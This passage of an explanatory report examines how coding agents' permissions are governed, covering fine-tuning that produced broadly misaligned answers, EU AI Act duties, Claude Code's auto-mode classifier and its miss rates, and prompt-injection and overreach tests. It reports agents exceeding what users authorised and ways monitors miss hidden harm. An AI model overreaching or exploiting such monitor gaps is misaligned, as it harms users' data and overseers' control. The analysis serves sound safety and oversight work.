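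Both models are long obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the likely mechanism is more general. The examples train the model to follow instructions, and few or none train it to refuse, so it can become less likely to refuse.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley et al., *Nature*, January 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave people. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect went away when the training requests asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

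An ordinary company's code contains some security flaws, but the experiment trained only on flawed code, so a team that fine-tunes a model on its own repository shouldn't expect the same outcome. The experiment still shows that a team can't predict what fine-tuning will change from the intended task alone, so it should repeat its safety tests afterwards, including those that seem unrelated to the task.

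A host can require such a test. Microsoft, for example, evaluates fine-tuned models for harmful responses and records whether each one is fit to deploy. Nobody does this automatically for a model that a customer fine-tunes on its own machines. A test for harmful answers may also miss changes in an agent's actions, such as deleting files more readily.

### Usage policies and suspension

A developer or host can forbid by contract what it can't prevent technically. Google tells customers who loosen its filters that they must still comply with its policy on prohibited uses. Microsoft may suspend or end access for customers who break its code of conduct and don't fix the problem.

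These policies target misuse. Running an agent in bypass mode on a laptop that holds production keys is unwise, but it probably doesn't break any usage policy. The provider would have grounds to act only if the agent did something prohibited, such as attacking another company.

Suspending an account can also cut off teams that did nothing wrong. If 20 teams share one account and one team's agent triggers a suspension, all 20 lose the agent, including any that depend on it for urgent repairs. A provider that knows this will hesitate to suspend a large customer over a doubtful case, and may first slow the customer's requests or ask for an explanation.

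### Who has which duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Anthropic and OpenAI are providers, and a company whose programmers use Claude Code or Codex is a deployer. If that company builds its own agent on an Anthropic or OpenAI model and sells it under its own brand, it becomes the provider of that agent.

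A deployer doesn't become a provider by changing a permission rule, and rarely becomes one by fine-tuning the model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification.

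Few customers will come near that threshold. The fine-tuning in both experiments above used a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for a model's original training, yet it changed the models' behaviour considerably. Computing power is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's refusals still work, even though it is easy to measure.

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect those models from theft. For models that were already on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

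The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Separate bans on practices such as social scoring have applied to both providers and deployers since February 2025.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to covering agents' settings. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep logs for at least six months. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, for example by having an office agent rank job applicants.

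The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most of these high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Writing software isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses, so these duties don't cover most coding agents. For these agents, the duties now in force apply mainly to the company that made the model. The law leaves the deploying company largely free to decide how much its teams' agents may do without asking for approval.

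### Should the developer police its customers' settings?

A developer could go further than it does now by checking its customers' settings for dangerous combinations. It could then warn those customers, or refuse to run the agent until they changed their settings.

The main argument for this is scale. An administrator who sees only one company may take a broad rule for Python as one person's odd choice, while the developer can see that the same rule appears at thousands of companies and that its own prompt suggested it. The developer can also learn from an accident at one customer and protect the rest, who may never hear of it. Smaller customers would gain most, since many of them have nobody assigned to review an agent's settings.

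But the developer usually can't judge a particular case, because it may not know which keys the agent can access or what the team's manager has approved.

Suppose 10,000 sessions run in bypass mode and 1% of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones would raise 585 alarms, and only 90 would be correct. A customer that receives mostly false alarms will soon stop paying attention to them, as its programmers do with permission prompts.

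The developer could improve its accuracy by collecting more information about each customer's files, credentials and network. That would reduce the customer's privacy and create records worth stealing. Companies that negotiate to keep people from reading their prompts are unlikely to want the developer to keep a list of their production keys. Some are also bound by promises to their own clients.

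OpenAI raises a broader objection to deciding too much on its customers' behalf. It writes that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Letting an agent push code without review is a smaller matter, but the same concern applies to a company that could impose its view of acceptable risk on a large share of the world's programmers.

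The objections apply most strongly to the developer judging individual exceptions from outside. They apply much less to fixing the agent's own suggestions, because the developer can make the agent suggest narrower standing approvals without knowing anything about the customer or collecting more data. A check that runs on the customer's machine and reports only to the customer's administrators would also avoid most of the loss of privacy. It could report that bypass mode is on and a production key is readable, and the administrators would know whether the team had a good reason.

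## Do safer defaults work better than relying on each team?

A developer that doesn't want to judge each customer's settings can still choose the defaults. Claude Code is the best-documented case. Until August 2026, its sessions started in Manual mode, which relies on the user to judge each command. They now start in auto mode, where a classifier makes most of those judgments. The change reduces human review for users who carefully read every prompt, so whether it is safer depends on how well people were reviewing commands.

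Many protections in coding agents still depend on somebody turning them on. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for ten kinds of security mechanism in 40 coding agents. Nine of the ten are protections, and 83 of the 175 confirmed cases of these (47%) were off by default. The paper's total is 109 of 205 because it also counts the option to skip approval prompts, which is safer off.

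### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order. It first applies any matching permission rule, then approves read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. It sends nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to block when in doubt and gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning. Actions that pass run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the second reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

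In March, Anthropic reported that the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by its own staff. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but also let more dangerous actions through. In a set of 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%.

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. The drawback is that the classifier lacks the information the agent has gathered. If the agent tries to delete job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

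When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why so it can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. In a job that runs without a user, there may be nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with its other work.

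### Overriding a rule without editing it

Auto mode also overrides some of a team's existing settings. The payments developer in the earlier example had a rule that allowed every Python program, so the script that deleted customer records ran without a prompt. In auto mode, Claude Code would have ignored that rule and sent the script to the classifier. It also ignores rules that allow the whole shell, other interpreters or a package manager's run commands.

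Anthropic has overridden a permissive rule on every machine that uses auto mode, without editing anyone's settings file or persuading the rule's owner to delete it.

This still might not have saved the customer records. The classifier can evaluate a script that the agent wrote during the session, but it has no access to the database, so it may not be able to identify which records customers still need. Its input would also include the developer's request to clear out old records. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's words as permission for more than they covered.

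Anthropic calls its list of broad rules a best effort and says any such list will be incomplete, so some risky rules may still let commands skip the classifier.

A developer can also loosen a default for everyone. In March, auto mode blocked direct pushes to the main branch by default. According to the current documentation, the agent can push to any ordinary branch of the repository it is working in, including main, although the classifier still checks what the push contains. A team that relied on the old behaviour would see no change in its own settings files, but it would need an ask rule to require a person's approval before each push.

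### What Anthropic measured

The main evidence for the new default is the experiment described earlier, in which paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their prompts and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Anthropic reports that they refused fewer commands as prompts accumulated, while the classifier's block rate stayed level.

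The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. If both had reviewed all 1,053 commands, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A second check by people as inattentive as these testers would therefore add almost nothing. But a careful reader who catches more than 89% of such commands is safer in Manual mode.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking projects of their own. The wording of the planted commands also made the danger clear, which is the easiest case for a classifier that reads text. The experiment didn't compare how often people and the classifier refused harmless commands.

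The figures from real use are harder to interpret because they depend on how many sessions Anthropic's safety system flagged. In the flagged sessions described earlier, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If each mode had 24 harmful sessions, but the system flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the percentages would be the same as these.

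That could happen if, for example, the system flags sessions in which the classifier stopped something dangerous. Auto mode was also optional in May and June, when these sessions took place, so the people who chose it may have had different habits or work. Both problems remain even though the gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The 17% miss rate comes from real overreach, so it is more relevant to daily use than the results from planted commands. But it represents only about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model and added rules, so the rate may be different now.

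Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of Apollo's synthetic attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections against each of three Claude models in auto mode, ten times each, and none succeeded. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it sounds, because the models resisted nearly every attack even without its classifier. In bypass mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models.

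The same test gives better evidence for automatic review in general. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer. Anthropic notes that OpenAI updated the reviewer after the test. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI agent security, welcomed Anthropic's results but asked for more independent confirmation.

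### What independent tests found

The least favourable independent result comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), which tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Part of the reason was that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions it did review and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. But it does show that the classifier was much worse at judging the scope of a request than at recognising an obviously dangerous command.

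In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in October on 682 tasks with a built-in danger. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran without any approval. In another 102 tasks, they hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and 71.6% without approval, a difference of nine tasks.

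Any reviewer that sees only the command will have difficulty detecting hidden harm. `make clean` might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the reviewer hasn't read. Wu and colleagues used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design rather than the version customers get. The runs without approval also used a different program around the model, which could explain some of the difference.

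The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy, shows a reviewer what the command did, and then keeps or undoes the result. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, the share of harmed tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9% in the hidden-harm test and from 14.8% to 10.0% in the other test. Caper also blocked fewer harmless versions of the hidden-harm tasks, 2.0% instead of 3.9%. However, the researchers built the hidden-harm test themselves to show this weakness. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as a message to another server.

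To avoid interruptions, auto mode lets through more actions that a task doesn't need, as a test outside coding shows. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences on a series of such actions, such as paying an unknown account during a routine banking job, and gave more weight to the more harmful ones. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total, while the other four defences allowed 8% to 11% when they used the same model to decide.

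But auto mode refused at most 8 of 316 legitimate actions, while the others refused between 17 and 102. It also lowered the agent's task completion rate by only 3.4 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues could score auto mode only on actions that its agent agreed to propose, so it was tested on a slightly different set of actions from the others.

Even a fairly simple reviewer can be much better than none. Zhu and colleagues ran six coding agents on tasks containing attacks, either with a small model reviewing permission requests or with no approval. The attacks achieved 95.6% of their aims without approval and 29.2% with the reviewer. The reviewer also reduced the share of legitimate requirements the agents met from 95.4% to 77.1%, though not in Claude Code. The result is a useful comparison for teams that now use bypass mode, although the reviewer wasn't auto mode's own classifier.

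### Who received the new default

In March, auto mode was an optional preview for Team customers, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it in isolated environments. Five months later, it became the default on ordinary laptops for the Pro, Max and Team plans, with Enterprise customers and those who use a cloud provider to follow.

Anthropic says that since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan and provider. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against version 2.1.322 on November 12, agrees. Both list two exceptions that start in Manual mode: automated jobs, and organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. An October notice said Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change, but that notice was about the rollout to most other Claude apps.

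The documentation describes what the product does but has no figures on how many companies' agents now run in auto mode. A company that holds back updates may still have the old default, and administrators can choose another mode or turn auto mode off.

The new default also has the least effect on the people with the most permissive settings. If someone's own settings file selects bypass mode and no other file sets a mode, their sessions keep starting in bypass mode unless they agree to switch.

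Suppose agents propose 1,000 dangerous commands, spread evenly over all sessions, and a quarter of the sessions run in bypass mode, as they did in June. If everybody else used Manual mode and behaved like the testers, about 898 of the commands would run. Moving the Manual sessions to auto mode would reduce that to about 333, if the classifier performed as well as in the experiment. The sessions still in bypass mode would account for 250 of those. Moving those sessions to auto mode too would reduce the total to 110.

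Real sessions differ from the experiment, and some bypass-mode sessions run in containers where they can do little damage. Still, the calculation shows why a company that adopts the new default should also find out who still uses bypass mode and why.

### Changed defaults in cloud services

Cloud companies have tightened permissive defaults before, mostly without changing existing customers' settings. Amazon's storage buckets were already private by default when the 2018 scan found thousands of them open to strangers, so someone had opened them after they were created. In April 2023, Amazon began turning on a second protection, Block Public Access, for every new bucket. It overrides policies that would make the bucket public, so the owner has to turn it off before opening the bucket to everyone.

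This should prevent accidents caused by one careless policy. It doesn't stop an owner from turning off the block to get rid of an error, and Amazon didn't apply the change to buckets that were already open.

GitHub made a similar change in February 2023, when it made read-only access the default for new organisations and for new repositories in personal accounts. Nearly all the workflows that Koishybayev and colleagues studied had write access because that was the default at the time. Existing organisations kept their setting, and their new repositories inherit it. A company that joined GitHub in 2020 could therefore create a repository today whose workflows have write access by default, unless an administrator has changed the organisation's setting.

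| Changed default | New deployments | Existing deployments |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Amazon storage, April 2023 | Block Public Access is on | No change |
| GitHub workflows, February 2023 | Read-only in new organisations and personal repositories | No change, and old organisations pass their setting on to new repositories |
| Claude Code, from August 2026 | Auto mode | Auto mode after an update, unless a setting selects another mode |

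Claude Code's default could extend to existing users partly because the change disrupts their work less. A programmer who moves from Manual mode to auto mode mostly sees fewer prompts, whereas workflows that publish releases would have stopped working immediately if GitHub had removed write access from every old workflow.

Both cloud changes lack good before-and-after data. The 2018 scan and the workflow study measured the old defaults, but neither appears to have a published follow-up that separates new deployments from old ones. The other bucket study, *Stratosphere*, can't show the new default's effect because it first appeared in 2021, before Amazon made the change. Outsiders also can't normally see a bucket's creation date.

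The workflow study suggests that the effect on new organisations was large, since so few people had narrowed the old default. People may be more likely to change a strict default, though, because a workflow with too little access fails and somebody has to fix it, while one with too much runs normally. If they restore write access to the whole repository instead of granting it to one workflow, much of the benefit disappears.

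### The case for letting teams decide

Any central default will be wrong for some teams. A team that upgrades a library overnight in a container gains almost nothing from a classifier if the container holds nothing worth protecting. The classifier could still wrongly block an action and leave the job unfinished in the morning. On Enterprise and API accounts, requests to a separate classifier also count towards the customer's usage.

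Even auto mode needs information about a company's systems to work well. Anthropic says the classifier initially trusts only the working folder and the remote repositories configured for it. It can block routine work in the company's other repositories and storage until someone lists them. The team that uses an agent is most likely to know which systems it needs.

Stricter controls can also cost a lot of useful work, depending on what they restrict. Zhu and colleagues compared several of them on and off:

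| Restriction | Change in attack success | Change in legitimate requirements met |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 points | −34.0 points |
| No network access | −56.3 points | −24.5 points |
| List of permitted commands | −48.1 points | −1.5 points |
| List of forbidden commands | −40.4 points | +5.2 points |

The two largest losses came almost entirely from requirements that couldn't be met without writing files or using the network. The two lists still allowed most of the legitimate work, and blocking an attack sometimes protected that work. Zhu and colleagues used different tasks for each restriction, so the table can't be used to rank them. But the results suggest that administrators should find out what a team's agent needs before removing a whole capability.

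If they don't, the team may look for a way around the restriction. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. This is one customer's account in a product announcement, but it fits what users have said elsewhere about dismissing prompts. It is harder to know how often strict locks lead people to use unapproved tools, because a company's agent logs cover only the tools it supplies.

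Anthropic also reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. It could be, but wrong blocks alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, as it did among Anthropic's staff, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block.

### Exceptions with limits

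An organisation can keep a safe default and still let teams make exceptions. It can give an exception an end date, make a named person responsible for it, or allow fewer prompts in return for narrower access. The evidence for these options is uneven.

The approach tried most is to narrow an agent's access in return for fewer permission prompts. Anthropic said in 2025 that its sandbox had reduced these prompts by 84% in internal use. That figure measures interruptions rather than accidents, but the sandbox also limits what a bad command can reach. In the *Options, Not Clicks* experiment, people used standing approvals more readily when each one covered less. Caper makes a similar trade by letting a command run without approval as long as it first runs where the system can undo it.

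Auto mode already allows very short-lived exceptions. If the classifier blocks a force push, which can overwrite a branch's history, the user can approve it in conversation but has to name the branch. The approval normally covers only that action. When a sandboxed command needs the network, the classifier can allow access to particular addresses for that command alone. Anthropic doesn't report how much harm either limit prevents.

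Sharma and colleagues' study comes closest to testing access that shrinks automatically. Progent, one of the defences in the study, can narrow an agent's permissions during a task based on which resources the agent turns out to need. It allowed 10.3% of the weighted total of unneeded actions with narrowing and 16.0% without. It allowed almost the same share of necessary actions in both cases, 90.2% with narrowing and 88.8% without. At least in these tasks, removing access as a task proceeds can make an agent safer without blocking more of the actions it needs.

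None of these studies tested an exception that lasts for months, which raises different problems. Suppose the payments team gets permission to use bypass mode in a container until June 30, while it moves to a new database. If the move runs late, the agent starts asking for approval on July 1, and the quickest fix is to make the exception permanent. A reminder a week before the deadline would give the team time to ask for two more weeks instead.

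Renewals also take time. If 20 teams have five exceptions each and renew them every 90 days, somebody has to review about 400 requests a year. At ten minutes each, that takes about 67 hours, and a reviewer who nearly always says yes may stop reading the requests, as people do with permission prompts. It makes sense to reserve end dates for exceptions that could do real damage, such as those involving production credentials.

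Naming an owner for each exception takes little effort and gives the security team someone to ask, but its effect on agents' settings is also untested. Someone else should also check the exception, because the owner can change jobs and leave nobody who understands it.
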